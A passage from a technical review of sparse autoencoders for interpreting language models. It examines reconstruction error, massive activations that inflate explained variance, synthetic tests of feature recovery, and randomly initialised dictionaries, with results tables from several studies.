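$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\sum_{i>m} w_i y_i}_{\text{unlearned features}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense component}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \left(w_i y_i - \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i\right)}_{\text{introduced error}} ,$$

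where $y_i$ is a feature's direction, $w_i$ its strength, and the hats mark the dictionary's approximations. Curved concepts are a fourth possibility, which overlaps with the other three.

The best evidence that the residual contains features the SAE didn't learn is that researchers can find them. In *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) froze an existing SAE, trained a second one with 1,024 latents on the first one's residuals for a particular kind of text, and added the two outputs together. The second SAE used about five latents per token, compared with roughly 50 for the first.

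| Text | Original dictionary | EV before | EV after | Share of missing variance recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | Llama Scope | 0.551 | 0.702 | 34% |
| Chemistry | Qwen | 0.571 | 0.716 | 34% |
| Russian | Llama Scope | 0.657 | 0.713 | 16% |
| Russian | Qwen | 0.455 | 0.725 | 50% |
| UN debates | Llama Scope | 0.668 | 0.756 | 27% |
| UN debates | Qwen | 0.693 | 0.774 | 26% |

On general text, the second SAE changed the scores by less than 1%. The few extra active latents are unlikely to explain the gains. When Koriagin and colleagues instead fine-tuned the whole Qwen dictionary on UN debates, explained variance on the debates rose to 0.850 with only 50 active latents, but on general text it fell from 0.719 to 0.515. The missing structure is learnable, but the latents in the original dictionaries represented other things. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a slightly earlier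 paper, describes a related method that trains SAEs in sequence, each on the reconstruction error left by the previous ones.

**Dense components.** The sparsity constraint discourages a dictionary from representing a signal that is present on nearly every token. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents active on more than 10% of tokens. They removed the subspace spanned by these latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE, which learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents had no such effect. The dense signals therefore come from the model. Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others affect how certain the model's predictions are.

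However, the dictionary did contain these signals, often as pairs of latents pointing in nearly opposite directions. They show that activations have dense components, but not how much of the residual those components account for. A control experiment by Gao and colleagues gives more direct evidence on that question. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, doubling the width of SAEs trained on Gaussian noise would lower their error by about 3%, compared with about 16% for GPT-2 small activations. Noise-like components in the activations would therefore disappear from the residual slowly as dictionaries grow.

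A dictionary may use many latents on one curved feature and have too few left for rare features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models training as a division of latents among features. The $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and giving $n$ latents to a curved feature reduces its loss to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$, where $N$ is the total number of latents. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, ten times as many latents find only 6.3 times as many features. In one simulation, a single very common curved feature took most of the latents, and a dictionary with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

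We don't know whether this happens in real models. In the experiments of Michaud and colleagues, SAEs divided a perfect circle among dozens of latents, but adding latents stopped helping far sooner when the points also varied in distance from the centre. Real curved features may cause little trouble if they vary in the same way. One way to check for the problem is to look for large groups of decoder directions with cosines close to 1. Under the model, such groups should appear when many latents cover one low-dimensional shape.

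Engels and colleagues suspect that the dictionary itself introduces most of the nonlinear error. To test this, they used an SAE's reconstructions as data, since these are sparse sums of known directions. They passed the reconstructions through the SAE again, with some latents removed to imitate unlearned features. They added noise to the input to simulate the dense component, and noise to the output to simulate introduced error. The linear estimate had a correlation of 0.98 with the input noise, and the nonlinear estimate had a correlation of 0.90 with the output noise.

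The same test failed on sums of random vectors, where a nonlinear error appeared even without noise and was largest at intermediate numbers of removed features. Overlap between unlearned and learned features may explain this. When the overlap is even, the FVU is $f$ in every direction and the regression predicts a share $f$ of the error. By the earlier arithmetic, the nonlinear FVU is then $f(1-f)$, which peaks at $f = 0.5$. An FVU of 0.20 would give a nonlinear FVU of 0.16 with no introduced error. The nonlinear error is only the part that a linear function of the activation can't predict, so it can include ordinary unlearned features that share directions with learned ones.

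Unlearned features and dense components probably account for most of the linear error. The nonlinear error is harder to explain because crowded features and wrong decoder directions could produce the same result.

### Dictionaries for medical text

If a dictionary misses features because it has to cover too many subjects, then restricting it to one subject should leave a smaller linear error. O'Neill and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 20 of both Gemma 2 models with about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers, then repeated the dark matter analysis with Gemma Scope as the comparison. The medical SAEs had 15 to 20% higher explained variance than Gemma Scope across sparsity levels, and higher loss recovered. Their latents were also more specific. One fired on infectious mononucleosis and another on the sense of taste, while many Gemma Scope latents active on medical text responded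 to words like "often" or "used".

On Gemma 2 9B, both the size and the direction of the residual were less predictable for the medical dictionaries than for Gemma Scope. This supports the view that general dictionaries leave out learnable features of specialised text. O'Neill and colleagues go further and conclude that a medical dictionary of reasonable size can learn every feature the subject requires. But they also report a higher nonlinear FVU for the medical dictionaries, which counts against this conclusion. The nonlinear FVU is a share of the activations' variance, so the nonlinear error grew even though the residual as a whole shrank. If part of that error consists of crowded features, the medical dictionaries are still missing some features.

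### A biased inventory of directions

Anyone who studies the angles or clusters in a dictionary is working with a non-random sample of the model's features. Korznikov and colleagues found in synthetic data that training for reconstruction favours the most frequent features. O'Neill and colleagues cite work on Claude 3 Sonnet, which could list all of London's boroughs. Researchers found features for only about 60% of them in a dictionary with 34 million latents. A map of the boroughs' decoder directions would therefore omit about 40% of them, probably the ones mentioned less often.

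Text unlike an SAE's training data makes the bias worse. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), which used an SAE trained on chat data for Llama 3.1 8B, reports that such text often has a larger reconstruction error and needs more active latents. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* applied an SAE trained on web text to other data and looked for latents that could improve by absorbing part of the residual. The clearest cases were latents that had learned formatting in web text and fired on whitespace in code, where the whitespace carries structure that the dictionary had not represented.

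According to the same paper, a missing feature can stay in the residual if it varies widely while each of the dictionary's latents is off. A missing feature that occurs only with a learned one can instead shift the direction of the learned feature's latent. Suppose a dictionary has a "dog" latent but no "labrador" latent, a third of dog tokens concern labradors, and the two features have equal strength and lie at right angles. If the latent fires at a constant strength, squared error is lowest when it points along "dog" plus a third of "labrador", 18 degrees from "dog". Missing features can therefore distort the angles between the remaining directions. They can also leave gaps that make two clusters look separate or make a concept seem to have fewer dimensions than it does.

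### Checking the residual before studying geometry

An analyst can find many of these problems with the activations, their reconstructions and a few regressions:

1. Collect activations from text like that in the planned study, and compute the FVU and $\gamma$ on it.
2. Fit a linear regression from activation to residual on a large sample, and test it on other text. Engels and colleagues used 150,000 activations with fewer than 5,000 entries each. Compute the share of the total squared error that the regression predicts. If it is much higher than the FVU and $\gamma$ is close to 1, the dictionary is probably missing particular subspaces.
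3. Apply PCA to the predicted residuals. The leading components show where the linear error lies. If the structure under study has a known subspace, compute the FVU inside it as well.
4. For a named concept, average the residuals separately for each value, such as each day of the week. If the dictionary misses nothing systematic about the concept, these averages should differ less and less as the number of prompts grows. If the weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1 and the dictionary reproduces it with radius 0.6, the averages will lie on a circle of radius 0.4.
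5. When there is no named concept, train a small SAE on the residual and read what its latents respond to. Clear latents related to the subject are directions that belong in the inventory.

The comparison in step 2 can reveal a problem with a dictionary but can't rule one out, because a residual that is hard to predict may still contain features that overlap with learned ones. Step 4 therefore matters even when step 2 finds no problem.

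## One direction that holds most of the variance in GPT-2 and Qwen

The first two of these checks rely on the FVU, which can hide large errors in GPT-2, Qwen and other models where one direction holds most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the effect in ten language models. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explain 99.96% of the variance but miss 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

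### Massive activations

The dominant direction comes from a few very large entries of the vector. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls these entries massive activations. An entry qualifies if it exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the 40,000 or so entries for a short sentence qualify. They always occur at the same two positions in the vector, and the largest is about 2,600, compared with a median of 0.2. GPT-2 has them only at the first token of a text, while some other models also have them at punctuation marks and at words such as "and" or "of".

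These numbers hardly vary from one text to the next. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the four entries in LLaMA2-7B to their average values, mean accuracy on five tests stayed at 68.9%. Setting them to zero lowered it to 36.8%. The model evidently needs the numbers but uses them as constants. One use is in attention, where many heads put most of their weight on the tokens that carry these numbers. Researchers call those tokens attention sinks.

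*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how massive activations arise. One or two early layers write them into the residual stream, the middle layers leave them there, and the last few layers add nearly opposite values that cancel them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the fourth and fifth of 28 layers write them and the last two cancel them. The entries always become large together in almost fixed ratios, so the vectors that contain them all point in nearly the same direction. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise reports that massive activations appear abruptly in one layer and then keep their direction.

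A small share of tokens is enough to dominate the variance. Suppose that ordinary activations have length 1 and average to zero, and that a share $p$ of tokens has activations of length $\ell$ along one further direction. That direction then holds

$$w_1 = \frac{p\,\ell^2}{p\,\ell^2 + 1}$$

of the total variance. If one token in a hundred is 50 times as long as the rest, $w_1$ is $25/26$, or 96%. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a similar bound for a single passage, without subtracting the average. If the first token's squared length is $c$ times that of all the other tokens together, the leading direction holds at least $c/(c+1)$ of the total squared length. They also tested the cause in Llama 3 8B by preventing the first layer's MLP from writing to the first token. That token's activation then stayed within twice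 the length of the others, and the concentration in one direction largely disappeared.

The dominant direction is the first principal component, PC1. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 holds between about 70% of the variance (Gemma-2-9B) and 99.9% (Qwen-2.5-7B). In Pythia-160M, its share is 10% after the first layer, 93% after the fourth, and 78% two layers before the end. In randomly initialised copies of Pythia-160M, PC1's share never exceeds about 5%, so the concentration results from training.

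### Splitting the FVU

The error along PC1 and the error outside it are at right angles, so their squares add up to the total squared error. If PC1 holds a share $w_1$ of the variance, dividing by the total variance gives

$$\mathrm{FVU} = w_1\, \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1 - w_1)\, \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside}} .$$

The share rule gave only an upper limit on the error in a subspace. Here the two parts cover the whole space, and one of them is almost zero: in these dictionaries, the error along PC1 was less than 0.3% of the total. That leaves

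$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside}} \approx \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1 - w_1} .$$

For Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.888% of the variance and the overall FVU is 0.00037. Dividing this FVU by the remaining fraction of the variance, 0.00112, gives an FVU of 0.33 outside PC1, about 890 times the overall figure. The table shows six of the models, each with TopK dictionaries that use 64 active latents.

| Model | Variance on PC1 | Overall FVU | FVU outside PC1 | Ratio |
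|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.33 | 890 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.14 | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.26 | 31 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.23 | 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.047 | 0.21 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.067 | 0.22 | 3.3 |

The Qwen dictionaries have the lowest overall FVU of the six and those for Gemma-2-9B the highest, but outside PC1 the Qwen dictionaries have the highest. An FVU of 0.0004 limits the change in a typical distance to about 3%, while an FVU of 0.33 allows a change of up to 81%. The 3% limit applies mainly to distances between ordinary tokens and the few tokens with massive activations, and researchers studying concepts are unlikely to measure those distances.

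Those few tokens are less than 2% of the text but also account for about a quarter of Qwen's squared error outside PC1. In a separate evaluation that left them out, the FVU outside PC1 was 0.28, so the dictionaries miss a lot of the variance on ordinary words too.

### Different latents for the same direction

PC1 also affects which latents a dictionary contains, because an SAE can combine different sets of latents to produce the same direction. Suppose PC1 lies along the first axis and the activation is $(10, 0, 0)$. One training run might learn the directions $(0.5, 0.87, 0)$ and $(0.5, -0.87, 0)$. With a strength of 10 each, they add up to the activation, because their parts outside PC1 cancel. Another run might learn $(0.5, 0, 0.87)$ and $(0.5, 0, -0.87)$, which add up to the same activation at the same strengths. Both reconstructions are exact, but the cosine between a direction from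 one run and a direction from the other is only 0.25.

Something similar happens in trained dictionaries. Delisle and Tan trained five SAEs on GPT-2 with different random starting points and data orders. They ranked each SAE's latents by importance, measured as the rise in the model's loss after setting a latent to zero in the spliced reconstruction. They counted a latent as matched if its decoder direction had a cosine of at least 0.7 with that of some latent in another run. On average, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random.

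Most of the unmatched latents point partly along PC1. GPT-2's dictionaries have about 65 of them, and the other models' dictionaries have between 38 and 106. Their importance is partly an artefact of deleting them one at a time. Removing the first latent in the example leaves $(5, -8.7, 0)$, which has a large component along an axis where the original activation had none. To test this explanation, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top latent's contribution that lies outside PC1. The total rise in GPT-2's loss was 97% of the rise from removing the latents entirely, although the reconstruction of PC1 hadn't changed.

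The figure of 47 out of 50 depends on how the latents are ranked. When Delisle and Tan replaced a GPT-2 latent's strength with another of its own non-zero values, instead of zero, 83% of the top 50 had a match. When they set the strength to zero but left the first token out of the ranking, 70% had a match. In Pythia-1.4B, however, most of the top 50 remained unmatched even with non-zero replacements.

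The sparsity penalty also matters. Under TopK, the pair in the example has no penalty as long as it fits within the limit on active latents, whereas an L1 penalty is 20 for the pair and 10 for a single latent along PC1. Adding an L1 penalty to GPT-2's TopK dictionaries raised the share of matched latents in the top 50 from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction error. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty had match rates of 95 to 100% in all eight models tested. But the penalty didn't keep PC1 out of the decoder directions. The number of GPT-2 latents pointing partly along PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300, though these latents became more consistent between runs.

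For a geometric study, the TopK result means that some apparent structure may be an accident of training. At tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, about 63 of the 64 active latents point partly along PC1. Anyone grouping latents by which ones fire together would probably find them as a tight cluster, with no common concept behind it and with different members after retraining. (Retraining also changes many latents that have nothing to do with PC1.)

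### Removing the component before training

The proposed remedy keeps PC1 away from the SAE:

1. Subtract the average activation and compute PC1 on the training data.
2. Remove each activation's component along PC1 and train the SAE on what is left.
3. When using the dictionary, add the removed component and the average back to the reconstruction.

The last step is essential because both models depend on PC1. Fixing this component at its average raised Qwen's loss from 2.58 to 8.44 and GPT-2's from 3.93 to 4.73. But PC1 seems to carry little information about the text, since linear classifiers for sentiment, topic and emotion worked equally well on activations with and without it.

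The remedy lowered the FVU outside PC1 by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 0.33 to 0.22. In the eight other models where this was measured, it fell by 0.8% to 4.9%. Splice loss fell by 44% in Qwen and by 1% to 11% in the other models. The rise in the share of the top 50 latents with a match was much more widespread. In the models where important latents had been less reproducible than average, that share rose from between 4% and 40% to between 73% and 99.5%.

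Qwen probably gained most because PC1 took up latents even on ordinary tokens, where about 27 of the 64 active latents in its standard dictionaries pointed partly along PC1, compared with about 3 in GPT-2. Two thirds of Qwen's improvement still came from the rare tokens with very long activations. On ordinary tokens, the squared error outside PC1 fell by about 15% in Qwen and 2% in GPT-2, and these smaller reductions are the relevant ones for most geometric questions. The remedy also stores one extra number per token, the component along PC1. With 63 active latents instead of 64 to compensate, Qwen kept nearly all of its gain, and three other models kept 68 to 80% of theirs.

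Automatic descriptions of the most important resulting latents became more accurate for GPT-2, the Pythia models and Qwen, but less accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. The performance of classifiers limited to 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point on average.

Simply leaving the longest activations out of training is riskier. GPT-2 dictionaries trained this way were slightly better on ordinary tokens, but splicing them in on all tokens gave a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for standard dictionaries. Qwen dictionaries trained this way were worse even on ordinary tokens.

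Someone working with a published dictionary can't easily retrain it, but can set aside every latent whose decoder direction has a squared cosine of 0.01 or more with PC1. This removes 0.7 to 3.9% of the latents in use. Of the 50 most important latents that remained, 77.5 to 96% had a match in another run. The filter changes only which latents are studied, so the reconstruction error stays the same.

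### First tokens, passage length and published dictionaries

In some models, dropping the first token of each passage solves the problem. PC1's share of the variance falls from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. It only falls from 96% to 92% in Pythia-1.4B and stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B, because those models also have massive activations on other tokens. If Llama's input lacks the special token that normally opens a text, PC1 still holds 91% of the variance after dropping the first token.

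Passage length has a similar effect on the score, because first tokens make up a larger share of shorter passages. Delisle and Tan evaluated one published dictionary for Pythia-160M on passages of 128 and 2,049 tokens. Explained variance was 97.6% on the short passages and only 88.1% on the long ones, even though the FVU outside PC1 improved slightly, from 0.19 to 0.18.

Results for other published dictionaries depend largely on what their makers did with the longest activations:

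- **Gemma Scope 2**, Google's collection for the Gemma 3 models, has an FVU outside PC1 that is typically 2.1 times the overall FVU. One dictionary for layer 13 of Gemma-3-1B explains 83% of the variance overall and 64% outside PC1.
- **Gemma Scope and Llama Scope** typically have ratios of 1.02 to 1.05 when the evaluation leaves out the special tokens at the start and end of texts. Some layers are worse: the ratio is 1.56 at layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, next to the layer that Engels and colleagues examined most closely.
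- **OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries** show the effect of rescaling: one of them has a ratio of 1.03 on the rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones.
- **Qwen Scope**, a collection for Qwen models, excluded extremely long activations from training. Its typical ratio is 99 on all tokens. At the early and middle layers, leaving out the longest 0.8% of activations brings the ratio down to about 1.03.

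Image models can have the same problem. Dictionaries for DINOv2, a vision model from Meta, explain 98.7% of the variance but miss 34% of the variance outside PC1. The score of 0.9978 for the SAE on aircraft images therefore needs the same check.

### A research log on model size

If PC1 is more dominant in a larger model, explained variance can rise with model size while the reconstructions get worse. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a research log by one individual, reported such a pattern in February 2026. It compared TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M at three depths, with 8 to 256 active latents. In the middle layers, the larger model had higher explained variance at all six sparsity levels, but splicing in the reconstructions damaged its predictions more, relative to its original loss.

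The gap was widest with 8 active latents:

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 80.7% | 96.1% |
| Total variance per token | 227 | 4,131 |
| Squared error per token | 44 | 161 |
| Rise in loss after splicing | 66% | 76% |

The squared error nearly quadrupled, but the variance grew 18-fold, so the score improved. A measure in the log of how evenly the variance is spread over directions puts PC1's share in the larger model between 85 and 92%. If the SAE reproduced PC1 exactly, it missed between a quarter and a half of the variance in the other directions.

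The evidence that performance gets worse with size is much weaker than the evidence that explained variance is inflated. Each setting had only one training run, and the confidence intervals for the two spliced losses overlap. The log's loss score is also non-standard because it divides the rise in loss by each model's own loss. Most importantly, the SAEs were trained on only 10 million tokens. With 100 million tokens and 32 active latents, the order reversed, and splicing raised the loss by 8% in the larger model and 10% in the smaller one. The author acknowledges all of this and attributes at least part of the original gap to undertraining. The larger model with 8 active latents had no such longer run.

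### Reporting explained variance for a geometric study

An analyst should report explained variance separately for the whole space, for the space outside PC1, and, if the subspace that contains the structure is known, for that subspace. The analyst should also give PC1's share of the variance and the length of the passages, and say whether the figures include first and special tokens. If the dictionary rescales its inputs, the scores should be for the activations whose geometry is under study, whether original or rescaled.

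For example, suppose a circle of weekdays in Qwen-2.5-7B lies in a plane with a tenth of the variance outside PC1. That plane holds 0.011% of the total variance, so by the share rule the dictionary could lose the circle completely and still explain 99.96% of the total. An FVU of 33% outside PC1 makes this risk obvious, and the FVU inside the plane would show whether the dictionary had lost the circle.

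The choice of average needs the same care because it can change explained variance. Suppose the weekday activations lie 0.3 from their own average, which lies at distance 1 from the average of all text. A dictionary that reconstructs every weekday as the weekday average has a squared error of 0.09. If variance is measured from the average of all text, it is $1 + 0.09$, and explained variance is 92%. If it is measured from the weekday average, it is 0.09, and explained variance is zero. Zero is the right score because the reconstruction is the same for Monday and Friday.

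## Synthetic data with known features, and dictionaries with random directions

Separating the dominant direction from the rest makes explained variance less misleading, but the score still doesn't show whether the decoder directions match the model's own features. Nobody can check this in a language model, because its true features are unknown. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from known features and counted how many of those features SAEs found. They also trained dictionaries on real activations while keeping the directions wholly or mostly random, and some of these dictionaries scored close to ordinary ones.

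### 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions

The artificial activations have 100 dimensions, and the true features are 3,200 random directions of length 1. Each feature turns on independently of the others, with a strength near 1, and an average of 20 are on in each activation. There are 32 features per dimension, which matches the ratio of latents to dimensions in the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries. Earlier synthetic tests typically used about 2 features per dimension. Every SAE has 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number that are on.

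A feature counts as recovered if the nearest decoder direction has a cosine above 0.8 with it. Random directions would not meet this standard, since the nearest of 3,200 in 100 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.35.

In the more realistic version of the test, the most common feature is active in about one in 16 activations and the rarest in about one in 316,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK recovered 9% (297), JumpReLU 7% (225), and Matryoshka a similar share.

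The gap was even wider when all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered three features each, with an explained variance of 0.67. The data determine the features in principle, because any 100 random directions in 100 dimensions are linearly independent, so the spark condition holds for up to 50 active features. The failure therefore comes from the SAEs and their training. TopK and BatchTopK differ mainly in whether the limit on active latents applies to each input or to a whole batch.

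When frequencies vary, the SAEs find the common features first because reconstructing them reduces squared error the most. If features are independent and about equally strong, each one's share of the variance is proportional to how often it is on. The most common feature then has 20,000 times the variance of the rarest, and the most common 9% of features account for about 60% of the total. An SAE could miss the rarer half of the 3,200 features and lose less than one percentage point of explained variance. Rare features also appear in few training examples, so latents get few updates towards them.

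### How far the synthetic result carries over

The synthetic features were uncorrelated, unlike real features. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation but doubt that correlations would help SAEs that already fail without them. They also ran the four designs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso with more structured correlations between features. Recovery here is the average cosine between a true feature and the nearest decoder direction.

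| Design | Active latents | Explained variance | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| TopK | 100 | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU | 20 | 0.84 | 0.44 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | 20 | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Matryoshka | 100 | 0.84 | 0.38 |

Explained variance does better on this benchmark. With 20 active latents, it ranks the four designs in the same order as recovery. But it doesn't show how high recovery is. TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100 have nearly the same explained variance, but their recovery is 0.64 and 0.49, respectively.

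The first set of artificial data may also be harder than real activations because its features are more crowded. An SAE's encoder detects a feature from little more than one inner product with the activation. With the true direction, that product is about 1 for an active feature, plus interference from the other active features, typically about $\sqrt{20/100}$, or 0.45. This much interference gives about 40 inactive features a product above 1, twice the number of active features. If Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 random feature directions in 2,304 dimensions with 160 active, the interference would be 0.26, and only about five inactive features would exceed 1. The 9% recovery rate is therefore not an estimate for Gemma. But crowding can't fully explain that low rate, because TopK handled the same interference.

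Other synthetic data also favour TopK. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* used trained SAE decoders as starting points for a slower, classical method of dictionary learning. With a TopK decoder as the starting point, the match with the true latents rose from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds. With random directions, it began at 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. ReLU and JumpReLU decoders gave a smaller head start.

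### The wrong number of active latents

Those SAEs had the correct L0. Nobody knows how many features are on in a language model's activations, and setting L0 too low can make a wrong dictionary reconstruct better than the true one.

The red triangle example shows why. The red triangle at $(3,3)$ combines both true directions, "red" and "triangle". If only one latent may be active at a time, the true dictionary reproduces the other two activations exactly but reconstructs the red triangle as $(3,0)$ or $(0,3)$, for a total squared error of 9. Tilting the "triangle" direction to about $(0.53, 0.85)$ lets one latent approximate both the triangle and the red triangle, which reduces the total squared error to 3.4. Explained variance rises from 0.25 to 0.71, but the angle between the two directions falls from 90 degrees to 58.

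Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, found the same effect in trained SAEs. Their synthetic data had 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, and the features fired in correlated patterns, with 11 active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. An SAE with an L0 of 5 learned wrong directions but had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features restricted to the same L0. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the wrong dictionaries explained more than twice as much variance as the true one.

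A smaller experiment with five features and a true L0 of 2 showed how the learned directions become incorrect. Feature 0 was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated. The SAE started at the correct solution but moved away from it when trained with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of feature 0. When feature 0 was negatively correlated with the other features, their latents gained a negative component of it.

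In a geometric study, cosines between decoder directions may therefore measure which features occur together. Two concepts that share many contexts would have similar decoder directions even if the model represents them at right angles. A curve of reconstruction accuracy against L0 can't reveal the problem, because at low L0 the wrong dictionary would reconstruct more accurately than the true one.

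When L0 was too high, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many latents were still correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every latent. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) reports a toy case where too high an L0 did more harm. A small network compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and kept 22 of them, and an average input contained fewer than two features. A TopK SAE with four active latents found all 22 kept features. One with 13 active latents had about 1/34 of the reconstruction error but found only 11% of those features.

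Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest using the decoder to find the right L0. Most decoder directions have a projection near zero on a typical activation if each represents one feature, but many project noticeably on it if they are mixtures. In the 50-feature data, their measure of these projections was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and the average cosine between decoder directions was about as good a guide. On Gemma-2-2B, the L0 selected using the projection measure also gave the best results for detecting known concepts with a few latents. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have too low an L0. Their method depends on features being nearly at right angles, so a study of whether certain features overlap can't take minimal overlap as proof that the dictionary is right.

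### Dictionaries with frozen random parts

For real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction may move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above.
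- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder weights stay random, so chance largely determines what each latent responds to. The thresholds and the decoder still learn.

They trained all versions on 500 million tokens, using activations from layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. Besides explained variance, they used three tests that people often cite as evidence of meaningful latents. The first, like the description test in the dark matter study, checks how well a description of a latent predicts where the latent fires. Another, sparse probing, measures how well one latent, or a group of five, detects a concept such as sentiment or the language of a text. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test.

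The third test, causal editing, copies selected latent strengths from one token to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris" to make the model place Paris in Japan. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts, such as the language spoken in Paris, stay the same.

These are the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 160 active latents:

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
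|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On the description test, the soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90. (The abstract gives 0.87 for the soft-frozen version.)

The abstract says that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, with scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder, and the other two come from the soft-frozen one. No single baseline matches the trained SAE on every measure. The soft-frozen decoder is clearly worse at probing, especially with five latents, and the frozen decoder is much worse at causal editing.

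Support for full training is also stronger in statistical tests across layers, models and designs than the abstract suggests. With three training runs per setting, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on probing with one latent, and 20 of 30 on causal editing.

The causal editing results outside layer 12 are weak evidence that random dictionaries work nearly as well as trained ones, because even the fully trained dictionaries there score little better than an edit that changes nothing. Such an edit scores 0.5, since it never alters the intended fact and always preserves the others. At layer 19 of Gemma-2-2B, every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51, including the fully trained one. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder dictionary had failed completely, with an explained variance of 0 and chance-level probing, yet it scored 0.485,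 compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

### Why random directions reconstruct so well

An explained variance of 0.57 from random directions looks impressive, but a wide dictionary with many active latents makes it fairly easy. Among 73,728 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one nearest to any given vector has a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Subtracting the vector's projection on that direction removes $0.09^2$, or 0.8%, of its squared length. If one repeats the step on the remainder 160 times, choosing the best direction each time, the share left over is about

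$$(1 - 0.0081)^{160} \approx 0.27 .$$

A search of this kind would therefore explain about 73% of any vector, including pure noise. An SAE's encoder reconstructs vectors less well than a search does, but real activations are easier to reconstruct than noise because they vary more in some directions than others. Drawing the frozen directions from a distribution with the covariance of real activations, rather than from a uniform one, raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

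With only 20 active latents, the same search would explain about 15%. A good reconstruction is therefore stronger evidence of learned directions at low L0, although Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that setting L0 too low distorts those directions.

### What a cosine of 0.8 leaves free

The soft-frozen dictionary comes much closer to full training than the frozen one, so it matters how random its directions really are. Write a latent's starting direction as $r$ and its final direction as $d$, both of length 1. At the limit of the constraint,

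$$d = 0.8\, r + 0.6\, v ,$$

where $v$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $v$ freely among the other 2,303 dimensions. The direction can turn by up to 37 degrees, with 64% of its squared length fixed by the random start and 36% open to learning.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature direction lying within reach of any of the 73,728 soft-frozen latents is below $10^{-315}$. Therefore, almost certainly none of these latents can point exactly along a given feature.

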